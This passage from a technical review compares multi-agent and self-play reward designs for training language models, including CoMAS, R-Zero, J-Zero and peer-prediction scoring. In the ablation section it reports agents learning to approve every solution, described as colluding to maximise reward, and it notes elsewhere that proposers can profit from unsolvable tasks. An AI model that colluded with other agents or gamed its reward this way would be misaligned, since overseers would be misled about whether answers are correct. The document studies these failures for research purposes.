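| Conversation (AutoGen) | 33.5 | +9.8 | +1.4 | −6.0 | +3.4 |
| Debate | 56.5 | +1.8 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +0.3 |

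CoMAS was the only method that improved on the untrained model in all 28 combinations of benchmark and setup. These results all come from one set of trained agents, so they are not independent, but such consistency would be surprising if training had no effect.

The paper's headline gain comes from the AutoGen setup, where training raises the score on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K by 19.8 points, from 52.6% to 72.4%. A single untrained agent that just answers the question scores 84.0%, and it also outperforms the trained agents in conversation on the other six benchmarks. Conversation badly hurts this small model's performance, and training recovers part of the loss. That is useful if the agents must converse for some other reason, but the gain is a poor measure of how much mathematics they learned.

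The other gains are small. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, the single-answer gain of 1.83 points equals three more problems solved. Xue and colleagues repeated the single-answer tests with five random seeds, and CoMAS did somewhat better than in the main table. Its average gain over the seven benchmarks was 2.0 points, against 1.4 for TTRL and 1.3 for MAPoRL, and its gain on HumanEval was 4.4 points. Random variation in the model's answers is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But all five repetitions tested agents from the same training run, and another run might have produced better or worse ones.

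A result on MBPP, another programming benchmark, fits the paper's account less well. TTRL, which received dummy rewards on every programming question, gained 3.4 points there with single answers, while CoMAS gained 2.2. TTRL also scored higher in the five-seed test, 58.3% to 56.3%. Perhaps learning from the mathematics questions carried over to code. Whatever the cause, a model can evidently gain this much on MBPP without any useful feedback on its code, so the CoMAS gain does not show that the agents judged code well. Controls with random rewards would help settle this.

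The table is also not evidence that peer evaluation beats correct answers, because MAPoRL gained little for a method with access to them. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with correct answers, and the model's average rose by 4.3 points over seven benchmarks that partly differ from those in the table. The training differed in too many ways for a direct comparison, but training with correct answers can clearly improve a model of this size more than MAPoRL did here.

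With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average gains from CoMAS were 1.5 points for single answers, 1.2 for voting, 1.6 for conversation and 0.8 for debate. Scores rose in 27 of the 28 combinations and stayed the same in one. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model does almost as well in conversation as alone (87.4% against 88.4% on GSM8K), so the large AutoGen gains disappear. Xue and colleagues did not report results for the competing methods at this size.

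### More agents, and different agents

CoMAS can run with a single agent that solves, criticises and judges its own work. Xue and colleagues compared this setup with groups of two and four agents, all copies of the 3-billion-parameter model. The average gain for single answers was 0.1 points with one agent, 0.3 with two and 1.5 with four. With voting, the average fell by 0.2 points with one agent but rose by 0.9 with two and 2.0 with four. Xue and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method scales with the number of agents.

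The amount of training data also rose with the number of agents. One agent trained on 48,000 outputs in total, two on 192,000 and four on 768,000. Four agents used 16 times as much data as one, or four times as much each, and they learned from longer discussions. A test of whether training with other agents matters would have to give the single agent eight rounds per question and as many outputs as each of the four received. In the AutoGen setup, training with other agents made little difference on GSM8K, where the single agent gained 20.8 points, slightly more than the group of four.

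The evidence for mixing different models is better. When Xue and colleagues paired the Qwen model with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from another company, the average gain was 2.2 points for single answers, 2.8 for voting and 2.1 for debate. The mixed pair beat two identical agents and even four, with a quarter of the total training data. They write that mixed agents consistently did better, but in the AutoGen setup the mixed pair gained 6.6 points and the identical pair 9.7. Still, agents from different families probably make different mistakes, so one can catch errors the other misses.

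### Taking out the critic or the judge

Two further experiments tested whether CoMAS needs both the critic and the judge. Without a critic, the judge scored each solution directly. The reward began at around 0.8 and then fell, because the judges became stricter. In one example, a solver had to calculate how much hydrogen a reaction produces. It set up the problem correctly and answered 0.323 moles, close to the correct value of about 0.325. The judge gave it a 1, faulting it for an approximation it had not made and for ignoring the container's volume, which cancels out of the equation. The training did not reward judges for being strict, but it also did nothing to keep their standards fixed.

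In the version without a judge, several critics each declared a solution correct or incorrect. The solver's reward was the share of critics who declared its solution correct, and the critics were rewarded for agreeing with one another. The reward rose towards 1.0 as the agents learned to approve everything. In the printed example, a solver asked for the voltage across a copper strip answered 0.95 volts, about 60,000 times too high. One critic reported a calculation error, redid the calculation, got the same number and declared it correct. In their conference slides, Xue and colleagues write that the agents "learn to collude". The agents don't need to plan this, because approving every solution gives both the solver and the critics the maximum reward.

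The experiments are strong evidence against rewarding critics for agreement, but weaker evidence of how much each part of CoMAS improves accuracy. For single answers, the version without a critic ended 0.8 points below the untrained model, and the version without a judge ended level with it. Xue and colleagues compare these results with the 1.5-point gain from full CoMAS, but that gain comes from four agents, and they state that the ablation experiments used two. With two agents, full CoMAS gained only 0.3 points.

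### What the reward curve can and cannot reveal

Each solution and its criticism together earn exactly 1, so the average reward over all agents must be 0.5, whether the judge is always right, always wrong or choosing at random. One agent's average can drift from 0.5 if it happens to solve more often or criticise better than the others. Xue and colleagues read the average reward in the full system, which stayed near 0.5, as a sign of stable and balanced training, but the reward rule would produce that average however training went.

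This holds if the curve combines the rewards for solutions and criticisms, but the paper describes it only as the "average normalized reward" of each agent. A curve for solutions alone would be somewhat informative, since it could rise or fall with the judges' generosity. Including the judge's own zero rewards would lower the average to about 1/3, so the curve probably leaves them out. The contrast with the two reduced versions is also partly arithmetic, because their rewards could drift towards 0 or 1, whereas the combined reward in CoMAS was fixed.

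A more useful check is whether the rewards match the correctness of the answers. Xue and colleagues used an answer-checking program to measure the judges' precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that were accepted). They report that both rose along with accuracy, and conclude that the gains did not come from exploiting the reward.

The figures permit a closer look. If a share $a$ of the answers is right, precision $P$ and recall $R$ determine the judges' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept:

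$$\text{FPR} = R \cdot \frac{a}{1 - a} \cdot \frac{1 - P}{P}$$

The last column below applies this formula, taking the accuracy on the validation questions as $a$.

| Training step | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4% | 39.5% | 20.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 42.1% | 46.3% | 38.1% | 32% |
| 20 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 35.0% | 31% |
| 30 | 45.8% | 50.1% | 29.0% | 24% |

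At the end, the judges accepted 29% of the right answers and 24% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Precision rose mostly because a larger share of the answers were right. A judge that accepted answers at random would have reached a precision of 45.8% by step 30. The gap between the acceptance rates opened in the first few steps and stayed at around 5 points, while recall fell after step 10.

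These are estimates, since the answers that the judges scored may not have been right as often as the validation answers. Reducing the three scores to accept or reject also discards whatever information a 2 conveys. Even so, the result casts doubt on the claim that agents learned from increasingly accurate rewards, though it doesn't prove that they learned nothing from those rewards. As Wilson and colleagues found for majority voting, wrong labels do little damage if their errors point in unrelated directions, and a small advantage for right answers could then add up over many questions. Validation accuracy did rise by 7.4 points, so something in the training worked, but nobody has measured whether the judges' errors were unrelated enough for the judging to explain the gain.

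### Votes from a different model

*Co-RL*, which shares an author with CoMAS, also derives rewards from peers, but without criticism or a judge. Two models each answer a question 12 times, and each model's most frequent answer becomes the label for the other. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues analyse this for a single question, treating all wrong answers as one. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that models A and B answer correctly, and let $V(p)$ be the probability that a majority vote is right. Over training, the probabilities change at the rates

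$$\dot p_A = q(p_A)\,\big(2V(p_B) - 1\big), \qquad \dot p_B = q(p_B)\,\big(2V(p_A) - 1\big),$$

where $q$ is always positive. So A improves exactly when B's vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and vice versa. They prove that both models converge on the right answer if $p_A + p_B > 1$ and on the wrong one if the sum is below 1. A model that learns from its own vote gets there only if its own probability is above one half.

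In their example, each model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, with the halves swapped between the two models. Alone, each would end up right on half of the questions. Together they end up right on all of them, because 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1. With chances of 80% and 10%, which add up to less than 1, the same theorem implies that both models end up wrong on every question, although each alone would still end up right on half. A peer's vote can therefore spread errors as well as corrections. It helps when the models have different strengths and are already right fairly often.

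This seems to have been true of the pairs used in the experiments. On difficult mathematics problems, exactly one model was right 29% to 31% of the time when Qwen was paired with Llama, as in training, compared with 19% to 25% when a model was paired with another sample of its own answers. Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and gave one of them reworded questions. The Qwen model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 42.1% to 49.3%, compared with 47.3% from voting alone and 47.4% from training with correct answers. Because the method trains two models, they also compared it with training both models separately, each with its own votes. When they pooled the two models' answers, the pairs that had taught each other still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

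In the CoMAS setting, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a vote over several answers, Yang and colleagues report an average of 63.0% for Co-RL against 58.9% for CoMAS. Part of the difference comes from pairing the Co-RL model with a partner from another family, whereas the CoMAS figure is for four identical agents. The mixed CoMAS pair reached 59.7%. Yang and colleagues also copied the CoMAS scores from the original paper, so differences in testing may explain some of the remaining gap, particularly on MATH-500, where Co-RL leads by 12.8 points. Even with a generous allowance for such differences, adding critics and judges has not yet been shown to be worthwhile on questions whose answers can be compared directly.

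*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers similar evidence from a simpler kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate its own solutions that pass a filter. Keeping solutions that agreed with a panel of other models raised the model's MATH-500 score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for keeping solutions that agreed with its own majority answer and 5.5 for keeping correct solutions. However, filtering by the panel lowered scores on two other benchmarks by 1.3 and 0.7 points. The paper does not estimate how much any of these figures would vary between runs.

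### Giving the critic a better reward

Voting cannot replace a judge for essays or summaries, because good answers all differ. Other work therefore keeps the critic but changes what earns it a reward. *RLAC* (2025) has the critic name a specific requirement that the output probably violates, and an external validator checks whether it does. Both the critic and the generator are trained on the result. A false but persuasive objection earns the critic nothing as long as the validator is accurate, whereas in CoMAS it earns as much as a true one.

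Another option is to reward the critic for being useful. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards. One scores the criticism by itself, for qualities such as being specific and faithful. Another ignores the criticism and gives 1 if the revised answer is better than the original, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The third, which the paper proposes, scores the criticism and the revision together, including whether the criticism found a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it. All three still depend on the judge's accuracy, but comparing two drafts is often easier than deciding whether one is correct.

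*SAGE* (2026) uses a critic to score questions and plans, and an external verifier to determine whether the final answers are correct. Like the judge in CoMAS, the critic earns reward only for keeping to the format. If it is unreliable, it can waste training without changing which answers count as correct.

### When to choose peer evaluation

The CoMAS design is worth considering when there are plenty of questions but no answer key, and answers cannot be matched against each other. Separating the judge's reward from the score it gives is a sound idea that other systems could copy. Having a critic oppose the solver is also sound, because the agents quickly agreed on everything when they were rewarded for agreeing. The results support using a small group of models from different families rather than a large group of copies.

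For mathematics and other tasks with short final answers, voting by a different model is simpler and has produced better results so far. If a validator can check individual objections, it should replace the peer judge. CoMAS is therefore best suited to open-ended tasks, and Xue and colleagues list its use on such tasks as one of its advantages. However, all seven of their benchmarks have answers or tests that a program can check.

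## Letting agents set and judge each other's tasks

People chose all 2,000 training questions in CoMAS. An agent could write the questions instead, but if it earns reward whenever another agent fails, it can set impossible tasks. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) offered an early solution, which gives one simulated body two controllers, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must undo what Alice did or, if the program can reset the environment, repeat it. Alice sets each task by doing it, so the task is possible as long as the environment allows her actions to be reversed or repeated.

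If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, they earn

$$R_A = c\,\max(0,\; t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -c\,t_B,$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts all the steps left in the episode. Suppose $c$ is 1 and an episode lasts 30 steps. When Alice walks 3 steps and Bob needs 10 to get back, Alice earns 7. If Bob never gets back, $t_B$ is 27 and Alice earns 24. A 12-step walk that defeats Bob earns Alice only 6, because $t_B$ is then 18. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do, which is probably also the one that Bob is closest to learning.

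Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, fully predictable world this ends with Bob taking the shortest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on some task, one of them would have a reason to change. Bob could gain by speeding up if Alice already set that task, and otherwise Alice could gain by starting to set it. In a test on a 25-position hallway, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because it never produced long walks. A trained Alice set longer walks as Bob improved.

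*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that deals with impossible tasks differently. One agent builds mazes and two others try to solve them: the antagonist, who is the builder's ally, and the protagonist. The builder's reward, called regret, is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. If the antagonist gets 0.8 and the protagonist 0.3, the builder earns 0.5. If the builder walls off the goal, all three agents get nothing. A builder rewarded only for the protagonist's failures tends to make mazes that nobody can solve. Agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with such a builder or on random layouts. However, the antagonist only approximates the best possible player, so the builder also earns nothing for a good maze that neither agent can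 solve yet.

In both methods, only the task setter's reward depends on other agents. The environment still determines whether Bob got back or the protagonist reached the goal. When a language model writes a mathematics problem, no environment checks the solution, so something else has to supply the answer.

### One question, two sources of answers

In R-Zero, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, took the answer from a vote. They start with two copies of the same model, a proposer (their "challenger") and a solver. The proposer writes a problem and the solver answers it ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the label, and $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match it. The proposer earns

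$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right),$$

where $|C|/B$ is the share of the batch made up of this question and others with similar wording. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. After a few updates the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which 3 to 7 of the ten answers match the label. The solver then trains on these with the usual majority-vote reward, and the cycle starts again.

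Preferring the middle makes sense because the solver learns nothing from unanimous answers, whereas a 50/50 split gives the most varied rewards. Huang and colleagues cite theory that links this variance to how much a model can still learn from a task. But $\hat p$ measures only agreement, so the large update expected from a split vote may not be in the right direction.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter as an outside check. One model plays both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the correct output. In some tasks the solver must predict that output. In others it must find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program itself. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.

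Take a question that suits both systems: how many whole numbers from 1 to 30 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3? The answer is 10. A common mistake is to subtract the 15 even numbers and the 10 multiples of 3 and forget that five numbers are both, which gives 5. Here is what each system does with two possible sets of ten answers, ignoring the penalty for similar questions:

| | Six say 10, three say 5, one says 20 | Six say 5, three say 10, one says 20 |
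|---|---|---|
| R-Zero's label | 10 | 5 |
| R-Zero proposer's reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Absolute Zero's label | 10 | 10 |
| Absolute Zero proposer's reward | 0.4 | 0.7 |

R-Zero gives the proposer the same reward in both cases and keeps the question in both. It weights each answer by its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. In the second case, if the solver trained on these ten answers, each wrong answer of 5 would get a weight of about +0.8 and each correct answer of 10 a weight of about −1.2. The filter makes such cases more common because it picks questions on which the vote is close. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o check 200 questions from each round and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The solver also eventually got worse.

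R-Zero still produced sizeable gains before that. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6% to 49.9% and Qwen3-8B-Base from 48.6% to 53.7%. Much of the gain did not require a trained proposer. The smaller model reached 45.0% and the larger 52.1% with questions from an untrained proposer, so training the proposer added 4.9 and 1.6 points respectively.

In the same tests Absolute Zero reached 46.4% and 52.7%. This is poor evidence that training with votes works better than training with an interpreter, because R-Zero practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code. Zhao and colleagues' own results with Qwen coding models also show encouraging gains of 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

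### One model in three roles

Voting requires short answers that a program can match. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a judge to cover other kinds of question. A single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, acts as proposer, solver and judge, and training in all three roles updates the same weights.

The proposer's reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for quality, difficulty and format. The judge rates the question's quality, mainly whether it is clear and solvable. Difficulty is 1 minus the average score the judge gives the solver's answers. Format measures whether the question is inside the right tags. The solver's reward is the average of the judge's score and a format score. As in CoMAS, the judge earns reward only for producing a readable score, so training does not directly make it accurate.

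The quality score has to discourage unsolvable questions, as regret discouraged unsolvable tasks in PAIRED, but the difference in reward can be small. An unsolvable question with a quality of 0.2, a difficulty of 0.9 and perfect format earns 0.70, while a good question with a quality of 0.9, a difficulty of 0.3 and the same format score earns 0.73. A filter keeps questions with a quality below 0.7 out of the solver's training pool, but the proposer is still rewarded for writing them.

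Chen and colleagues tested several versions on 22 benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.33 |
| Absolute Zero | 57.72 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, started from 16 questions the model wrote | 58.51 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, started from 967 real questions, half of new ones based on an existing question | 59.87 |

The headline gain of 4.54 points comes from the last row. Chen and colleagues gave the agents no answers to the 967 questions, but drew the questions from the training sets of 14 benchmarks that also appear in the test. The version with 16 starting questions gained 3.18 points and beat Absolute Zero by 0.8.

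Removing the quality filter lowered the score by 3.7 points, more than any other change the researchers tried, which fits the worry about unsolvable questions. Other results are harder to explain. When the researchers switched off the solver's training, the average still reached 57.79, so more than half of the gain came without rewarding any answers. Switching off the judge's training lowered the score by 2.6 points, although that training rewards only format. The roles share weights, so learning to follow a format in one role may help in the others, and the tests score only the text inside the answer tags. However, removing the format reward from the whole system lowered the score by just 0.4 points. The judge also marks down badly formatted answers, so that experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

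Sharing weights can also make results worse. When Huang and colleagues made one model play both roles in R-Zero, its mathematics average peaked at 47.3%, compared with 49.1% for separate models, and 63% of its first set of labels were correct, compared with 71%. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### Training the judge without its own scores

A judge that never improves may stop being useful once all the solver's answers score well. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) aims to keep the judge improving. The proposer and solver use Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3-8B-Base. The judge is a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads a task and an answer and outputs a number. The program converts this number to a score between 0 and 1, which is the solver's reward.

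If $\bar r$ is the average score of the solver's answers to a task, the proposer earns

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \bar r - \lambda\frac{|C|}{N}\right),$$

where the last term penalises near-duplicates in a batch of $N$ tasks, much as in R-Zero. A badly formatted task earns −1 or less. Unlike R-Zero's reward, this one keeps rising as a task becomes hopeless: if every answer scores 0.05, the proposer earns 0.95 before the penalty.

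A separate step filters out such tasks before the solver trains on them. The solver answers each candidate task several times, and the program keeps the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation. Suppose the four answers to one task all score 0.5, while the answers to another score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Both tasks give the proposer a reward of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Only the second is worth training on, because the solver can learn to prefer its better answers, assuming that the judge has ranked them correctly.

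The most original part is the judge's training. If the judge's own scores determined which answers it should prefer, training would reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead use pairs in which they expect one answer to be better because of how the agents produced it:

- In a role pair, the solver and the proposer both answer the same task. The label says that the solver's answer is better, since only the solver has trained to answer tasks.
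- In a subtask pair, the proposer splits the task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The label says that the combined answer is better than the solver's answer in one go.

The judge $J$ then trains to score the preferred answer $y^+$ above the other answer, $y^-$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the judge scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

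Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero beat R-Zero by 4.2 points on verifiable benchmarks and 8.0 points on unverifiable ones, such as creative writing, averaged over the two model sizes. Compared with the untrained models, J-Zero gained 9.5 points on the verifiable benchmarks and 11.2 on the unverifiable ones with the smaller model, and 7.9 and 10.2 with the larger one. About two thirds of its lead over R-Zero on the unverifiable benchmarks comes from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval, where another language model compares the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

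J-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model kept improving through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero, another judge-free method, peaked after two. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge matched it for three rounds and then levelled off. The frozen version finished 1.66 points lower on verifiable benchmarks and 4.44 lower on unverifiable ones, but still beat R-Zero by 3.1 and 3.7 points respectively. So a good deal of J-Zero's advantage came from having a judge at all and from training on a wider range of tasks, and the rest came from letting the judge learn.

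Training the judge also helped when the judge was a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, by 0.6 and 2.8 points. However, the small frozen judge beat the large frozen judge by 3.2 points on unverifiable tasks, a difference almost as large as the effect under study. Chu and colleagues also stopped each method as soon as its average on either group of benchmarks fell, so a chance dip could end a run. The ten-round result is promising but needs repeating with several runs per method.

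### When the expected order is wrong

To check the labels, Chu and colleagues had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, pick the better answer in each pair. In the first round it picked the solver's answer in 87.9% of role pairs but the combined answer in only 21.1% of subtask pairs. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, so by this measure about 54.5% of its labels were right, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement on subtask pairs passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, while agreement on role pairs fell to about 66%.

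Splitting a task helps only if the solver is reliable on the parts. If a task has four parts and the solver gets each right 90% of the time, it gets all four right about 66% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Splitting would then help a solver that gets the whole task right 60% of the time, but not one that gets it right 70% of the time. A poem or a joke may not split well however skilled the solver is. The simplest remedy would be to leave out subtask pairs until a small sample shows that the combined answers are better.

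Role pairs can fail too. The solver and proposer start as the same model, so neither has an advantage at first. On tasks that are too hard for both, one answer may be better only by luck. Chu and colleagues say the drop to 66% happened because the tasks got harder.

A more serious failure, and one that is harder to see, is that the judge's errors could enter the labels indirectly, through a solver trained on the judge's scores. If the judge overrates long, confident answers, the solver learns to write them and the proposer does not. Training the judge on the role pairs then reinforces its mistaken preference for such answers.

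Some evidence suggests that this did not happen here. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run. On the hard pairs, where the better answer is the plainer one, it rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. A judge that was learning to prefer polish should have done worse on these. But RM-Bench does not contain answers written by this solver, which are the ones most likely to exploit this judge.

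Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge altogether. The proposer writes a task $q$ and a hint $h$. The solver first writes an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens without the hint, and the program measures how much less likely the hint makes that answer:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions, and the solver learns to prefer answers written with the hint to those written without it. This reward closely resembles the influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues and has the same weakness, because a misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one. A proof shows that the method approaches the best policy, assuming that few hinted answers are worse than unhinted ones. After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose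 from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains are small, but an unhelpful hint presumably does less harm than a judge that the solver has learned to fool.

### How much human data "zero data" contains

R-Zero, J-Zero, G-Zero and Absolute Zero all describe themselves as working from zero data, meaning that people supply no training questions or answers once the loop starts. All four still begin with models trained on enormous amounts of human writing and with prompts that people wrote. R-Zero prompts its model for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. J-Zero's prompt lists kinds of task and gives two complete examples, one of them a request for a resignation email.

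The phrase applies least well to J-Zero because its judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, had learned before the first round from a large store of preferences that people helped to collect. The title of the paper that introduced the judge includes "preference data curation via human-AI synergy." J-Zero's solver then trains on the judge's scores. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge starts from an existing checkpoint. Their claim that no outside supervision enters holds for the new preference pairs, but not for the system as a whole.

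The results fit the idea that the judge passes on what it learned from people. The Qwen models were base models, with no later training as assistants, and they gained more than 10 points on unverifiable tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had such training, gained 0.35 points on unverifiable tasks with the same judge, and 1.9 on verifiable ones. The models also come from different families, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. Starting the same loop with a judge that had never been trained on human preferences would be a much better test.

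| System | What scores the solver's answers | Outside help beyond the starting model and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | A vote among its own answers | None |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | The same model acting as judge | 16 model-written questions picked by people, or 967 real ones |
| J-Zero | A separate reward model that keeps learning | The preference data behind that reward model |
| G-Zero | No score; hinted answers count as better | None |
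| Absolute Zero | A Python interpreter | The interpreter |

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a stricter version in which the models start from random parameters and train without human text. A generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and a learner trains to predict the resulting bytes. People still designed the language in which the programs run. With more computing power, the learner steadily improved at predicting natural data it had never seen.

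Other researchers have instead used more outside data. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver both use a search engine, so the questions can draw on documents that neither model wrote. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's proposer prompt and mixes human questions into the solver's training.

Outside information seems worth using whenever it is easy to get, and an interpreter is very easy to run. It would have caught the wrong 5 in the example above, however many of the solver's answers agreed on it. But an interpreter cannot grade a resignation email. It also checks only the answer, not the reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Absolute Zero sometimes produced "concerning chains of thought". For open-ended work, an existing reward model is a reasonable place to start,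 and J-Zero's results suggest that continuing to train it works better than freezing it. The designers should then count the reward model's preference data as part of the training data, and have someone outside the loop check a sample of the new pairs in every round.

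## Scoring answers by how well they predict other agents' answers

A judge that rates answers directly is useful only as long as agents cannot fool it. In peer prediction, the judge instead uses one agent's answer to predict another's, and the first answer receives a larger reward the more it improves the prediction. CoMAS could not reward its judge for accuracy because nobody knew the right score. In peer prediction, the other agent's answer shows how accurate the prediction was, even if nobody knows whether that answer is right.

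### From product ratings to a truth serum

The method comes from economics. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) wanted to reward people for honest product ratings when there is no objective measure of quality. Rewarding raters only for agreeing with each other gives anyone with an unusual experience a reason to hide it. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of customers and a bad one 45%. A disappointed customer can work out that the next customer still has a 54% chance of being pleased, so if only agreement is rewarded, the disappointed customer does better by claiming to be pleased.

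Miller and colleagues instead have a central program turn each report into a forecast of another rater's report. The rater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report. An honest complaint produces a forecast with a 54% chance that the other rater reports being pleased, and an expected score of −0.69. A false claim of satisfaction raises that forecast to 71%, which is less accurate and lowers the expected score to −0.75.

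The program needs accurate figures in advance for how common good products are and how often raters like each kind. Honesty is also only one equilibrium. It is a rater's best strategy if the other rater is honest, but raters could coordinate on something else.

Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) doesn't need the advance knowledge. It asks each respondent for an answer and for a forecast of how everyone else will answer. As set out by Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a respondent who gives answer $k$ and forecast $y$ earns

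$$u = \log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar x \,\|\, y),$$

where $\bar x$ contains the actual shares of the answers and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for answer $k$. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people expected, and the second penalises bad forecasts. If 40% of people answer no when everyone forecast 25%, each no earns 0.47 from the first term and each yes loses 0.22, although yes has the majority. The scheme works because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do. To them, their own answer is therefore the one that others are most likely to underestimate.

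There is good evidence for a related rule in human crowds. MIT News reports that picking the "surprisingly popular" answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, in tests that included general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several participants answer a question separately. The program then takes them in pairs. The source is the participant whose answer it is scoring, and the target is the participant whose answer it is trying to predict. A third model, the expert, makes the prediction. With $A_s$ and $A_t$ for the two answers, the source earns

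$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

To compute the first term, the program shows the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer, and measures the probability the expert gives to the exact text of the target's answer. It computes the second term the same way but leaves out all of the source's answers. In the paper's example, one participant answers a question about a rule of evidence in law with a story about mind-reading specialists. Showing the expert this answer lowers its log-probability for another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the first participant loses 16.4 points. A participant's final score is the sum of these differences over all targets and experts.

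If the answers are honest and the expert is well informed, the average score is the mutual information between the source's answer and the target's. The influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues averages to the same quantity, but here a source cannot raise its score by influencing the target, because the target never sees the source's answer.

The expert can also earn a reward equal to the sum of the two log-probabilities. This reward is highest on average when the expert gives its true probabilities. Qiu and colleagues did not use it because they did not train their experts.

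### What the theorems promise

A scoring rule is incentive compatible if honesty is each agent's best choice when the others are honest. The first theorem's two main assumptions are that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are correlated, such as how likely one participant is to say yes if another does, and that each participant's report depends only on the answer it privately arrived at. Under these assumptions, the scoring rule is incentive compatible, and no equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score than honesty does.

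The proof rests on the data processing inequality, which states that altering information cannot make it more informative about something else. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) credits Kong and Schoenebeck (2019) with the general result that rewarding agents by mutual information makes truthful reporting optimal. In practice, the correlation between agents' answers has to be estimated. For one such mechanism, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that when this estimate comes from data, the guarantee is exact only with infinitely many independent questions. A small language model with three examples is far from meeting that condition.

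Agents trained on different data will not share the same beliefs, so the second theorem lets beliefs differ. They must come from one common population and differ by a limited amount. Honesty is then almost an equilibrium, with probability $1 - \delta$: no agent can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. For this, the numbers of participants $n$ and experts $m$ must satisfy

$$m, n \ge \frac{16(I_0 + L_0)}{\varepsilon} \log\left(\frac{I_0 + L_0}{\varepsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right),$$

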